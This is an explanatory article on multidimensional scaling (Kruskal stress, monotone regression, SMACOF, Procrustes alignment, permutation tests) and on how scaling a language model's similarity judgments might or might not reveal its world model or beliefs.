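# Inferring a language model's world model from similarity judgments with multidimensional scaling

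## What is a similarity map, and what could one say about a model's beliefs?

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is a family of statistical methods that turn a table of distances into a map. An example in Personality Project's *Multidimensional Scaling*, a teaching page on statistics for psychologists, begins with the mileages between nine American cities: 206 from Boston to New York, 3,273 from Miami to Seattle, and so on through all 36 pairs. The program receives no latitudes and no coastline. It computes two coordinates for each city, so that the straight-line distances between the points reproduce the mileages as closely as possible. The distance between points x and y is

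d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)²)

with one more squared difference under the root for every further dimension. On the finished map Miami and Seattle lie 3,271 miles apart, two fewer than in the table, and Chicago and Denver lie 968 apart instead of 996.

The map comes out upside down, with Miami at the top and Los Angeles on the right, until the user reverses the sign of every coordinate. *The MDS Procedure*, part of the manual for the statistics package SAS, has a similar example, in which a map fits the flying mileages between ten cities almost perfectly but has north toward the bottom. Rotating, reflecting or shifting a whole map changes none of the distances in it, so the distances determine only where the cities are relative to each other, not which way is north.

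### From mileages to judgments of likeness

The numbers in the table can come from similarity judgments instead of miles. A similarity judgment is an answer, from a person or a language model, about how alike two or more items are, such as red and orange or honesty and loyalty. A researcher can collect these judgments for every pair of items and record them in a table, with larger numbers for pairs that are less alike. This table is called a dissimilarity matrix. Scaling turns it into a configuration, the set of points that makes up the map. Items judged alike end up close together.

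Groenen and Borg (2013), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling*, retell a classic case. In 1957 the psychologist Ernst Rothkopf published an experiment in which 598 people who did not know Morse code listened to pairs of Morse signals and said whether the two were the same or different. The more often listeners confused two signals, the closer together the scaling program put them. On the resulting map of 36 signals, one direction follows the length of the signal and another follows its mix of dots and dashes. The listeners had only answered "same" or "different", and both regularities are hard to see in the raw table. (The answers also depended somewhat on which signal came first, which a map cannot show; a later section takes up that problem.)

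Researchers can put the same kind of question to a language model, a program that computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given any piece of text. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a good model given the words "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". The model turns each fragment of the text into a long list of numbers, then recomputes that list at each of a series of stages called layers, mixing in information from earlier fragments. The list at a given layer is called a hidden state. Training first adjusts the model until it predicts a vast body of text well, then adjusts it toward answers that human raters prefer.

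A world model is an internal representation of how things in the world are related, which a system uses to answer questions or act. For example, an internal record of where cities are would help a language model predict text about them. Researchers who scale a model's similarity judgments hope to learn about its world model without examining its internals, much as psychologists hoped to learn about the minds of Rothkopf's listeners.

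### Origins of the method

Tables of distances are much older than scaling. Groenen and Borg reproduce a 1635 map of County Durham by the Dutch cartographer Jacob van Langren, printed beside a table of distances between its towns. Davison's *Introduction to Multidimensional Scaling and Its Applications* dates the start of the psychological literature to 1938, when Marion Richardson scaled judged similarities between colours and obtained a two-dimensional arrangement, and Gale Young and Alston Householder worked out the mathematics of recovering points from their mutual distances. Torgerson's *Multidimensional scaling* (1952) turned this work into a three-step procedure. The researcher first places the pairs of items on a scale of comparative distance. This scale has no true zero, because people's comparisons show how much farther apart one pair is than another but not how far apart either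 is. The second step therefore estimates the missing constant and adds it to every distance. Third, the researcher determines how many dimensions the distances require and computes the coordinates.

Torgerson's method is metric, meaning that it treats the numbers as distances whose sizes are meaningful. Psychological data rarely justify that assumption. Someone who rates one pair 6 and another pair 3 has probably put them in order, but may not have meant anything by the ratio. Shepard (1962), in *The Analysis of Proximities*, described a program that reconstructs a configuration when the data consistently rise or fall with distance but the exact function is unknown, so the program can rely only on their order. Shepard developed it at Bell Telephone Laboratories and recalled, in a passage quoted in Meulman's *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, that it first settled on a stable configuration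 on 17 March 1961. In 1964 his colleague Joseph Kruskal added an explicit measure of misfit, called stress, and a procedure for reducing it, which the next section explains. Davison reports that psychologists began to use scaling frequently only after these papers.

Many early users took the map literally. Groenen and Borg explain that these users thought a person compares two objects by placing both in a mental space, noting how far they differ on each attribute, and adding up the differences. Scaling would then "uncover" that space, in Kruskal's word. Decades of experiments showed when this describes human judgment well and when it does not. Groenen and Borg consider that research finished, and find that most people now use MDS simply to visualize a table of numbers. Researchers who apply MDS to language models are therefore using a method that has been good at finding order in judgments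 but much less conclusive about the process that produces them.

### Relations that mirror relations

We can connect the map to a mind with a weaker assumption than a literal mental space. In 1970, Shepard and Susan Chipman described this assumption, which they called second-order isomorphism, as the idea that the relations among representations resemble the relations among the objects they represent. Whatever represents a square in a person's head need not be square, but it should be more closely related to whatever represents a rectangle than to whatever represents a green flash. A table of similarities records these relations.

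Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, looked for such a correspondence inside gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google. They took 18 expressions for states of water, from "ice" to "boiling water", and a range of Celsius temperatures. For each concept, they averaged the model's hidden states over texts that express it and subtracted the average over texts that do not. They then computed steps within each domain, such as the step from icy to boiling water and the matching step from 1 to 100 °C. They tested whether steps that are alike among the water words are also alike among the temperatures.

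The two patterns agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Randomly shuffling the labels gave an average correlation of 0.31, because any two steps that share an endpoint look somewhat alike. But a step among the water words and its counterpart among the temperatures point in almost unrelated directions. Their average cosine was 0.07, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The training texts for the water words mentioned no numerical temperatures, and those for the temperatures mentioned no water words. The two domains share part of their arrangement and very little else, which Shepard and Chipman's idea allows.

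An old objection, from the mathematician Max Newman, is that such correspondences are trivial if we can define the relations however we like. If we name nine teacups after the nine cities and call two cups "near" whenever their namesakes are near, the teacups mirror the geography of the United States, but we have learned nothing about teacups. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), which compares language models with brain scans, accepts this point but argues that a match is not trivial when the relations on both sides are specific. The relations in that study were each word's nearest neighbours in the model and in the scans. A match found with MDS can also be nontrivial if the researcher decides in advance what counts as similarity and compares the map with something measured separately, such as mileages or other people's judgments.

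Even if a correspondence passes this test, the model may not use it. A tree's rings, for example, correspond to the years of its life, but the tree does not use that correspondence. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses accounts of representation that require both that an internal structure preserve a pattern of relations in the world and that the system exploit that structure.

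### Three things a map might reveal

If a language model's similarity judgments produce an orderly map, the order could come from the model's training text, from a habit in how the model answers, or from a structure the model uses to work out its answers. All three may contribute to a single map, but they support very different conclusions.

Text alone carries a lot of information about how things relate to one another. People write "Boston" near "New York" more often than near "Seattle", so a program that only counted which names occur together would pick up some geography. Descriptions can likewise preserve how scenes relate to one another, even for a reader who never sees the scenes. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) collected people's similarity judgments of photographs of natural scenes and of sentences describing them, and found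 that the two sets of judgments closely matched. A model's map may therefore be accurate and still show only that the model has absorbed how people write.

How often numbers and words appear in text can also distort a model's answers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. A similarity rating is also a number that the model produces as text, so some of the order in a map could come from how common particular numbers or words are.

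A stable pattern of answers is a stronger finding. It means that the model arranges the items in much the same way when the researcher rewords the question, reorders the items or asks again another day. Such a pattern helps predict what the model will do, which is useful even to someone with no interest in its internal workings. But answers to one kind of question may be a poor guide to answers to another. Ku and colleagues report that when researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether women are poor at management, it replied cautiously and advised against stereotyping. When they had it pair each word in a list with "Julia" or "Ben", it often paired "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "office" and "salary" with Ben. A map drawn from either kind of answer alone would miss part of the model's behaviour.

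The strongest finding would be a structure inside the model that helps produce its behaviour. Ku and colleagues think that scaling similarity judgments can place strong constraints on the underlying representation, but they also say that finding an orderly pattern in hidden states does not establish that the pattern produces the behaviour. To establish that, a researcher has to intervene, for example by replacing some of the model's internal numbers during a computation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. By this standard, the shared arrangement of water words and temperatures is an interesting correlation, but it does not show whether the model relies on that arrangement to answer a question about hot water.

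### What a belief requires

Even a structure that the model uses may not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like, and they treat all four as matters of degree. They look inside the model because they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. One can test a person's beliefs by offering a dollar if a claim is true and seeing which claims the person prefers to bet on, but a language model cannot collect the dollar.

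*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about questions on which the model ought to have true beliefs, such as settled facts that its training text covers well. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Accuracy alone is not enough, because many other properties correlate with truth in any practical set of test sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes, small programs that other researchers had trained to read from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true. The test statements contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve, so the probes had not been detecting truth in general.

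*Coherence* requires that the beliefs fit together. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent its negation as false, and should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup". This requirement is also easy to satisfy by accident, since "most Westerners believe it" is a fairly coherent property of sentences but is not the same as truth. *Uniformity* requires that one way of reading the representation work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Otherwise, a researcher cannot extend the reading to questions whose answers are unknown, which are usually the interesting ones. *Use* requires that the model draw on the representation, in the role a belief would play, when it computes its output. The natural test is again to intervene, by changing the part of the hidden state that supposedly marks a statement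 as true and checking whether the model's answers get worse in the expected way.

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these conditions for representations of whether a sentence is true, and a point on a map is not a sentence. But a configuration of points implies many comparative claims that can be true or false, such as that Denver is closer to Chicago than to Miami. For cities, a researcher can check accuracy against an atlas. For colours, the obvious standard is how people see them. For moral values, there may be no agreed fact to check, and a map that matches the average human arrangement shows that the model agrees with people, but not that it is right. Testing coherence and uniformity requires more judgments, with different wording and about other subjects. Similarity judgments alone cannot test use, because that requires access to the model's internal states.

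Suppose a language model rates how close each pair of the nine American cities is, and scaling its answers gives a recognisable map of the United States. The map could reflect how often the city names appear together in the training text, a stable pattern in the model's answers, or an internal layout of the country that the model also uses when someone asks for directions. The map would look much the same in each case, so choosing between these explanations, for this or any similar map, requires evidence beyond the quality of the map.

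## How does nonmetric scaling turn ranked similarities into a map?

Torgerson's metric scaling calculates a map from distances by algebra alone. Suppose that three towns lie along a straight road, with 1 mile from the first to the second, 4 from the second to the third and 5 from the first to the third. The researcher squares each distance and then double-centres the table of squares. This means subtracting from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, adding back the average of the whole table, and multiplying by −½. In symbols the result is −½JΔ²J, where Δ² is the table of squared distances and J is a matrix that subtracts averages. For the three towns it is:

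| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Third | −6 | −3 | 9 |

Each entry in the table is the product of two towns' positions, measured in miles from the average position of all three. The towns are at −2, −1 and 3, and −2 times 3 gives the −6 in the corner. To recover the positions, the program computes an eigenvector, a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the table multiplies it. Multiplying the table by (−2, −1, 3) gives (−28, −14, 42), the same list 14 times as large. The factor of 14 is the eigenvalue, and it sets the scale of the map because the squares of the coordinates must add up to it (4 + 1 + 9 = 14).

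A flat map needs two eigenvectors, one for each coordinate. Imperfect data produce more than two, and the researcher keeps the two with the largest eigenvalues. Meulman points out that dropping the others makes the distances on the map shorter than the dissimilarities in the table.

Ratings that are right only in their order can distort such a map. Suppose someone judges the three towns by eye, gets the order right, and answers 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 4 and 5. Metric scaling then puts the second town a third of the way along the road instead of a fifth. The same problem could have arisen in *Non-verbal Perception of Room Acoustics using Multi Dimensional Scaling* (2025), where 11 listeners rated 36 pairs of sounds from 1 (completely similar) to 7 (completely dissimilar). To avoid biasing the listeners, the researchers did not play examples of very similar or very dissimilar acoustics beforehand,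 so a 6 did not stand for any particular amount of difference. The researchers used only the order of the ratings. The same is largely true of the numbers a language model gives on a scale from 1 to 9 without examples, which may not stand for particular amounts of difference either.

Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw, in *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, describe rules of varying strictness for turning a dissimilarity δ into a target distance. Ratio scaling allows only multiplication by a constant, bδ. Interval scaling also allows an added constant, a + bδ. Ordinal scaling, the usual form of nonmetric scaling, keeps only the order of the dissimilarities, so it allows any function that never decreases as δ increases. They applied all three to correlations between eight items of an intelligence test, and the stress, Kruskal's measure of misfit, was 22.7% for ratio scaling, 8.0%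 for interval scaling and 1.5% for ordinal scaling. The ordinal map is not necessarily the most accurate of the three, because a looser rule can accommodate more kinds of data and so nearly always fits better.

### Why rank order is enough

Before Shepard, researchers guessed a formula for converting similarities into distances and then applied metric scaling to the result. Shepard combined the two stages, using only the order of the similarities. His program relied on the fact that the distances between N points can match any rank order in N − 1 dimensions. It started with the points in that many dimensions and adjusted them both to restore the correct order of the distances and to flatten the configuration into fewer dimensions.

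A ranking can determine a map because the number of comparisons grows very quickly with the number of items. Rothkopf's 36 Morse signals form 630 pairs. Ranking those pairs gives 198,135 comparisons, each of which determines which of two distances should be longer and excludes every map on which the wrong one is longer. A flat map of the signals has only 72 coordinates, and with so many constraints most points can move only slightly before some comparison fails.

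Shepard tested this on artificial data. He took known configurations of points, distorted the distances between the points with various increasing functions, and gave the program the distorted distances. It recovered the original configurations whichever function he used.

Kleindessner and von Luxburg proved a general version of the result much later. Their theorem, described in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015), covers items spread through a connected region of space that meets some further conditions. As the items fill the region more and more densely, the complete set of comparisons determines their positions, apart from the orientation, location and size of the map. The paper adds results on how fast the error shrinks and on judges who only compare distances from a shared item, such as whether A is closer to B or to C.

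The theorem has two conditions that matter for language models. First, the items must be points in a Euclidean space and the judgments must agree with the distances between them, which *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (2023) calls a realizable setting. A researcher who scales a model's judgments usually does not know whether the model arranges the items spatially at all, and cannot use the theorem to find out. Second, the items must fill a region. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) notes that the existing proofs therefore do not carry over directly to points on the surface of a sphere. The same is true of items that lie along a circle, such as hues. Scaling may still work well in these cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

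### Kruskal's procedure

Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, objected that most earlier methods had left it vague in what sense distances should correspond to dissimilarities. His own requirement was that the distances never decrease as the dissimilarities increase. He measured how far a configuration departs from this and searched for the configuration that departs least. The procedure has six steps:

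1. Choose a starting configuration, either at random or by metric scaling.
2. Compute the distance d between every two points.
3. List the pairs from most alike to least alike, and find the sequence of fitted values d̂ that is closest to the distances without ever decreasing down the list. This is monotone regression.
4. Compute the stress.
5. Move every point a little, in the direction that reduces the stress fastest (a gradient step).
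6. Return to step 2, and stop when the stress no longer falls appreciably.

The formula for stress is

stress = √( Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² )

where both sums run over all pairs. The numerator measures how far the distances are from the correct order. The denominator is there because a program could otherwise make the numerator as small as it liked by shrinking the whole map. Kruskal measured the errors in distances and not in dissimilarities, because subtracting one dissimilarity from another would use more than their order.

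Suppose four items are currently at A(0, 0), B(1, 0), C(1, 2) and D(3, 0), and a model has ranked the pairs from most to least similar as AB, AC, BC, BD, AD and CD.

| Pair, in judged order | Distance d | Fitted value d̂ | d − d̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| AC | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.16 |
| BC | 2.00 | 2.08 | −0.08 |
| BD | 2.00 | 2.08 | −0.08 |
| AD | 3.00 | 2.91 | 0.09 |
| CD | 2.83 | 2.91 | −0.09 |

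The distances should never fall from one row to the next, but they fall twice, after AC and after AD. Monotone regression replaces each run of out-of-order distances with its average. AC and BC average 2.12, which is still more than the 2.00 for BD, so all three are replaced with their average, 2.08. AD and CD are replaced with theirs, 2.91. The squared differences between the original and fitted distances add up to 0.052, and the squared original distances add up to 31, so the stress is √(0.052/31), or about 4.1%.

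The last column also shows how to improve the map. A and C are too far apart and should move closer, while B and C are too close and should move apart. The usual modern algorithm is SMACOF ("scaling by majorizing a complicated function"), which Jan de Leeuw introduced in 1977. *Stochastic non-metric MDS for noisy high-dimensional data* (2026) shows that, with the fitted values held fixed, each round is equivalent to a gradient step of a particular size. For each pair, both points move along the line between them by the pair's deviation divided by the number of items, which is four here. After one round, A is at (0.04, 0.04), B at (0.98, −0.02), C at (0.97, 2.00) and D at (3.01, −0.02). Running the regression again gives a stress of 2.5%.

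The algorithm is called "majorizing" because of how it chooses its steps. The misfit is a complicated function of all the coordinates, so in each round the algorithm replaces it with a simple bowl-shaped function that equals the misfit at the current configuration and is never below it elsewhere. The algorithm then moves to the bottom of the bowl. The misfit there can't be higher than the bowl, so a step never makes the map worse, and users don't have to tune the step size.

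The psychologist Louis Guttman proposed an alternative to monotone regression that sets the targets by sorting the existing distances and reassigning them to the pairs in the judged order. Meulman contrasts this method with Kruskal's. In the example, AC would get a target of 2.00 and BD a target of 2.24, and AD and CD would swap values. Both methods use only the order of the dissimilarities.

### How many items a map needs

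With further steps, the stress in the example can fall to zero, but very different maps achieve this. One leaves A and B where they started and puts C at (0.3, 1.9) and D at (3.1, 0). Another puts D at (10, −3), more than three times as far from A. All six distances are in the judged order on both maps. With only four points, that order barely constrains their positions, so we can't tell from the judgments whether D is a near neighbour of the others or a distant outlier.

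Six points are still too few for low stress to be good evidence of real structure. Borg (2020), in *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling*, applied ordinal scaling to random numbers with no underlying configuration. The two-dimensional maps had an average stress of 6.0% with six items and 19.0% with ten. Borg recommends using at least about ten items for a two-dimensional map, and also quotes an older rule of thumb of more than four items per dimension.

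More items also help when the judgments are noisy. Borg generated random two-dimensional configurations of 6 to 100 points, added random errors to the distances between them, and scaled the results, repeating this 3,000 times for each combination of size and noise level. Beyond about ten points, adding points raised the stress but generally brought the recovered map closer to the true one, so a map of many items can be accurate even if it fits noisy data rather poorly. More points help because scaling smooths out the errors in individual distances.

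Researchers can also test scaling with human judges if they build the items themselves. Borg describes a 1983 experiment in which people rated how different 16 rectangles looked from one another. The rectangles combined four widths with four heights, so the correct map was a four-by-four grid. Scaling the average ratings reproduced the grid, except that the steps along each side followed a logarithmic scale, as theories of perception had predicted. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model using items with known differences, but success would not show that the model arranges less orderly things, such as moral values, in a space.

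### Ties and whole-number ratings

Kruskal's method needs the pairs ranked by similarity, but a model that rates them in whole numbers from 1 to 9 ranks them only partially. Twenty items make 190 pairs, so on average about 21 pairs share each rating. The researcher has to decide how to interpret these ties.

The primary approach to ties lets the program give different fitted values to two pairs with the same rating, in whichever order fits the map best. The secondary approach requires equal fitted values for equal ratings. Mair and colleagues also list a tertiary approach, which requires only the averages of the tied groups to be in the right order.

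The choice can determine whether a configuration fits perfectly. In the four-point example, suppose the model had rated AB as the most similar pair, tied AC, BC and BD in second place, and tied AD and CD in last place. Under the primary approach, the starting configuration already fits perfectly, because all the distances in each group are shorter than all those in the next. Under the secondary approach, the fitted values are those in the table above and the stress is 4.1%.

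Breaking ties makes more sense if a rating of 5 covers a range of similarity that the scale is too coarse to express. Keeping them makes sense if the judge meant that the pairs were equally alike, but a whole-number rating seems to be weak evidence of that. However, the primary approach, which allows ties to be broken, places fewer constraints on the map as more ratings coincide. If a model gives every pair a 7, every possible map fits perfectly. A researcher should therefore check how many different ratings the model used before interpreting a low stress.

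In scikit-learn's *MDS*, a standard Python tool, the nonmetric mode treats a dissimilarity of zero as a missing value. Researchers often turn similarities into dissimilarities by subtracting them from the top of the scale. A pair that the model rated 9 out of 9 then has a dissimilarity of zero, so the most similar pairs have no influence on the map. Subtracting from 10 avoids this without changing the order. Version 1.7 of scikit-learn, released in 2025, also corrected the nonmetric mode and changed the formula for normalized stress to follow Kruskal's definition. Nonmetric maps from earlier versions may need to be computed again.

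Missing answers are easier to handle. If a model gives no answer for a pair of items, the software that Mair and colleagues describe gives that pair a weight of zero and fits the map to the remaining pairs.

### Local minima and repeated starts

Each step moves the points to reduce stress, so the procedure can stop at a local minimum, a configuration that no small change improves even though a very different one would fit better. This happens easily on a line, because two items that start in the wrong order have to pass through each other to change places, and the stress may rise on the way. In two or more dimensions, points can move around each other, and how serious the problem is depends on the data.

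The usual remedy is to run the procedure from many random starting configurations and keep the map with the lowest stress. Mair and colleagues tried this on similarity ratings of 12 countries, using ratio scaling. Starting from the metric solution gave a stress of 21.85%, and the best of 100 random starts gave 21.78%. Maps with nearly equal stress can still arrange the items differently, so the paper recommends a procedure by Borg and Patrick Mair in which the user saves all the solutions, compares them, and examines an example of each distinct type that fits acceptably. The user then picks the one that is easiest to interpret.

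This last step is risky when the subject is a language model. A researcher who expects a circle of values, for instance, may choose the most circular of several maps that fit about equally well. Reporting how many starts led to each type of map would let readers judge how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

According to Borg, starting from the metric solution is much less likely to lead to a local minimum than starting from a single random configuration. Scikit-learn now runs the procedure once from the metric solution by default. Earlier versions ran it from four random starts and kept the best result. Because every run with the new default starts from the same place, getting the same map repeatedly does not show that it is the best available.

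### Comparing maps with Procrustes alignment

The mileage map in the previous section came out upside down because distances do not determine a map's orientation. Rankings do not determine its scale either, because doubling every distance leaves their order unchanged. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* writes the changes that preserve the ranking of Euclidean distances as f(x) = λR(x) + b, where R rotates or reflects the map, b shifts it and λ rescales it. The horizontal and vertical axes therefore have no special meaning. If the items run from mild to intense, that direction is as likely to be diagonal as horizontal. A distance of 2 means only twice as far as a distance of 1 on the same map.

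To compare a model's map with a person's, a researcher first has to remove these arbitrary differences. Procrustes alignment does this by finding the shift, rotation or reflection, and change of scale that bring one configuration as close as possible to the other. (The name comes from the robber in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed.) If X is the target map and Y the map to be aligned, each with one row of coordinates per item, the problem is

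min ‖X − (ρYR + 1γᵀ)‖²

where ρ is the change of scale, R the rotation or reflection, and γ the shift, which the column of ones (1) applies to every item. The double bars mean that we square the remaining differences between coordinates and add them up. Unlike scaling itself, this problem has an exact solution and no local minima. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) used the formula to compare patterns from five language models with patterns from human ratings. The researchers reduced each pattern to ten points on a flat map and aligned every map to an average of them all.

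*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) applied nonmetric scaling to rock similarity ratings from models that process both images and text. It also allowed each dimension to stretch separately when aligning the results with a map from human judgments. That can be reasonable if models and people use the same attributes but weight them differently. However, stretching one dimension changes which items are close together, so a match after stretching is weaker evidence that the original maps agree.

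Even strict alignment makes unrelated maps look somewhat alike, because it maximizes their agreement. Borg generated 10,000 pairs of random flat maps for each number of points, aligned them, and correlated their coordinates. The average correlation was 0.57 with six points, 0.31 with 20, and 0.14 with 100. A correlation of 0.6 between a model's map of six emotions and a human one would therefore be unremarkable. By comparison, in Borg's simulation with noisy distances, interval scaling recovered maps of 20 points that correlated 0.92 with the true ones on average, even when the errors were about as variable as the distances.

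Correlating the two sets of distances can also mislead, although it requires no alignment. Borg gives the example of three points with distances of 1, 2 and 3, which lie on a line, and three others with distances of 2, 3 and 4, which form a triangle. The distances correlate perfectly although the shapes differ. Borg prefers the congruence coefficient, which multiplies matching distances, adds up the products, and divides by the overall size of both sets without first subtracting the averages. It gives the line and triangle less than a perfect score, but it is high even for random maps, averaging about 0.82 for 20 points. Both this coefficient and the correlation after alignment need to be compared with the values expected by chance.

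### Other kinds of distance

The distances so far have been Euclidean, the straight-line kind. City-block distance instead adds up the differences along each dimension, like the length of a walk through a grid of streets:

d(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂|

City-block and Euclidean distance are both Minkowski distances, which are computed by raising each difference to some power, adding the results, and taking the matching root. The power is 1 for city-block distance and 2 for Euclidean distance. Many early users of scaling supposed that people compare objects one attribute at a time and add up the differences. If so, city-block distance describes the process more literally.

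The choice of distance affects both the fit and what the map can mean. In the four-point example, the distance from A to C is 2.24 in a straight line but 3 by city blocks. For the same positions and judgments, using city-block distance raises the starting stress from 4.1% to about 12.5%. Rotating the map also changes its city-block distances. The point (1, 1) is 2 city blocks from the origin, but turning the map by 45 degrees puts it on an axis, only 1.41 away. A researcher can shift or resize a city-block map, reflect it across an axis or swap its axes without changing the fit, but cannot rotate it freely. The axes are therefore part of the solution, and the researcher can ask whether each corresponds to an attribute that the judge used. However, city-block maps are harder to compute because they have many local minima in any number of dimensions, so a single run is poor evidence about which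 attributes the axes represent.

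## How many dimensions should the map have, and how good must the fit be?

Scaling programs leave the number of dimensions to the researcher. The researcher cannot choose it by stress alone, because adding a dimension never raises the lowest possible stress. A flat map is also a three-dimensional map in which every point has a height of zero, so the best three-dimensional map fits at least as well as the best flat one. It usually fits better, because the program can use the extra height to correct some of the remaining errors.

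With enough dimensions, stress reaches zero whatever the judgments are. Three points can be equally far apart in two dimensions, as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Four can be equally far apart in three dimensions, as the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and n points can in n − 1 dimensions. We can then lengthen or shorten each distance slightly without changing the others, which lets us put the distances in any order. If a language model rated the similarity of 20 words at random, its answers would fit a 19-dimensional map perfectly.

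The researcher wants enough dimensions for the map to show real differences between items, but not so many that it also reproduces noise in the data.

### Kruskal's grades and criteria

Kruskal called a stress of 20% poor, 10% fair, 5% good, 2.5% excellent and 0% perfect. He based these grades on experience with real and artificial data, not on a calculation. He also suggested three criteria for choosing the number of dimensions. The first is an elbow in the plot of stress against the number of dimensions, after which further dimensions reduce the stress only slightly. The second is interpretability. A researcher who understands a two-dimensional map but cannot say what a third dimension adds should probably stop at two. The third is the known error in the data, since accurate judgments can support more dimensions than noisy ones.

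Colours make a good test because the researcher knows roughly how many dimensions to expect. Colours of equal brightness differ only in hue and saturation, so two dimensions should be enough. For 21 such colours, Kruskal obtained a stress of 7.27% in two dimensions, which is between a fair and a good fit. For 24 colours that also varied in brightness, the stress in three dimensions was 3.67%, which is between good and excellent.

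Kruskal also placed points at random in six dimensions and scaled the distances between them. With ten points, the curve had an elbow at three dimensions. Ten points form only 45 pairs, and a three-dimensional map has 30 coordinates to fit them, so it can reproduce most of the ranking of the distances even when the points come from a larger space. Someone who scaled a model's judgments of ten words and found an elbow at three could easily underestimate the number of dimensions in the same way.

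For Rothkopf's Morse code confusions, the stress curve did not show clearly how many dimensions to use. The two-dimensional map is easy to interpret, as the first section showed, but that is not evidence of how well it fits. Richie and Verheyen, in *Using cross-validation to determine dimensionality in multidimensional scaling*, report that many curves have no elbow. Stress declines smoothly as extra dimensions fit more of the noise, and two researchers can disagree about where it levels off.

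### The stress to expect by chance

Later authors proposed grades that differ from Kruskal's. According to Borg, one textbook advises that a stress above 10% should rarely be accepted, while a software guide calls anything under 10% excellent and anything over 15% unacceptable. Kruskal would have called 10% fair. A more basic problem with any fixed grade is that a map's stress depends heavily on how many items it contains.

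Researchers can measure this effect by scaling data that contain no pattern. In 1969 Stenson and Knoll, and separately Klahr, took this approach, scaling random data many times to see how much stress to expect. Borg's simulations with random numbers, which the previous section used to show that six items are too few, cover a much wider range. These are the figures for ordinal scaling in two dimensions, with 1,000 random sets for each number of items:

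| Items | Average stress | Stress below which only 5% of random sets fall |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 19.0% | 15.3% |
| 20 | 29.8% | 28.3% |
| 30 | 33.8% | 33.0% |
| 50 | 37.0% | 36.7% |
| 100 | 39.6% | 39.4% |

Suppose a two-dimensional map of a model's judgments about six emotions has a stress of 4%. Kruskal's grades put that between good and excellent, but random numbers for six items often give stress that low. A two-dimensional map of 50 words with a stress of 30% is worse than poor by the same grades, but random data for 50 items almost never give stress that low. The 50-word map is therefore much better evidence that the model's judgments follow some pattern.

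Strict limits on stress can also lead researchers to choose the wrong number of dimensions. In *The trouble with stress*, Dexter, Rollwagen-Bollens and Bollens (2018) describe a two-dimensional map of plankton communities whose stress was above 20%, a limit that reviewers of their earlier papers had insisted on. Adding a third dimension brought the stress below the limit but made the main trends harder to see. They also scaled subsets of 5 to 100 plankton samples from the Columbia River in two, three and four dimensions. Stress rose steeply up to about 20 samples, began to level off at 30 to 40, and was lower with each added dimension. Dexter and colleagues conclude that researchers should not apply the usual grades to maps with more than two dimensions.

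A map with high stress can still be accurate. Borg's maps of 20 points from very noisy distances closely matched the true configurations, even though their average stress was 18.2%, close to the level Kruskal called "poor". Conversely, Borg and Mair (2017) found in *The Choice of Initial Configurations in Multidimensional Scaling* that one data set can have many local minima with excellent stress that recover the true configuration badly.

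### Shuffling the judgments

Unlike tables of random stress, which assume that the data could have been any numbers, a permutation test uses the actual judgments. The researcher shuffles the ratings among the pairs, so the rating for "honesty" and "loyalty" might move to "honesty" and "wealth". The researcher then runs multidimensional scaling on the shuffled table and records the stress. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how well the same ratings fit when they are unrelated to the items.

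Mair and colleagues applied the test to nine measures of managers' performance, made up of ratings of three qualities by superiors, peers and the managers themselves. A two-dimensional map made with ratio scaling had a stress of 24.1%. Of 500 shuffled tables, 29.4% fitted at least as well, so the fit is no evidence that the measures form a two-dimensional pattern. Mair and colleagues also used interval scaling to map 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress reported by survivors of the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake. The stress was 18.4%, and fewer than one in a thousand shuffled versions fitted as well. For this test they shuffled the survivors' answers rather than the dissimilarities computed from them. Kruskal's grades would put both maps near "poor".

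Dexter and colleagues obtained an even clearer contrast by simulating two ecological communities, one in which certain species tended to occur together and one in which nearly all species could live anywhere. Two-dimensional maps of the two had about the same stress, just over 20%. The first community's stress was about 11 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 shuffled versions of its data, while the second's was slightly above the average for its own shuffled versions.

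When a language model rates pairs in whole numbers, shuffling its ratings has a practical advantage over using published tables because it preserves ties. If the model gave 60 pairs a 7, every shuffled table also has 60 sevens, so ties affect the real and shuffled maps alike. With no ties, shuffling is equivalent to drawing a random ranking.

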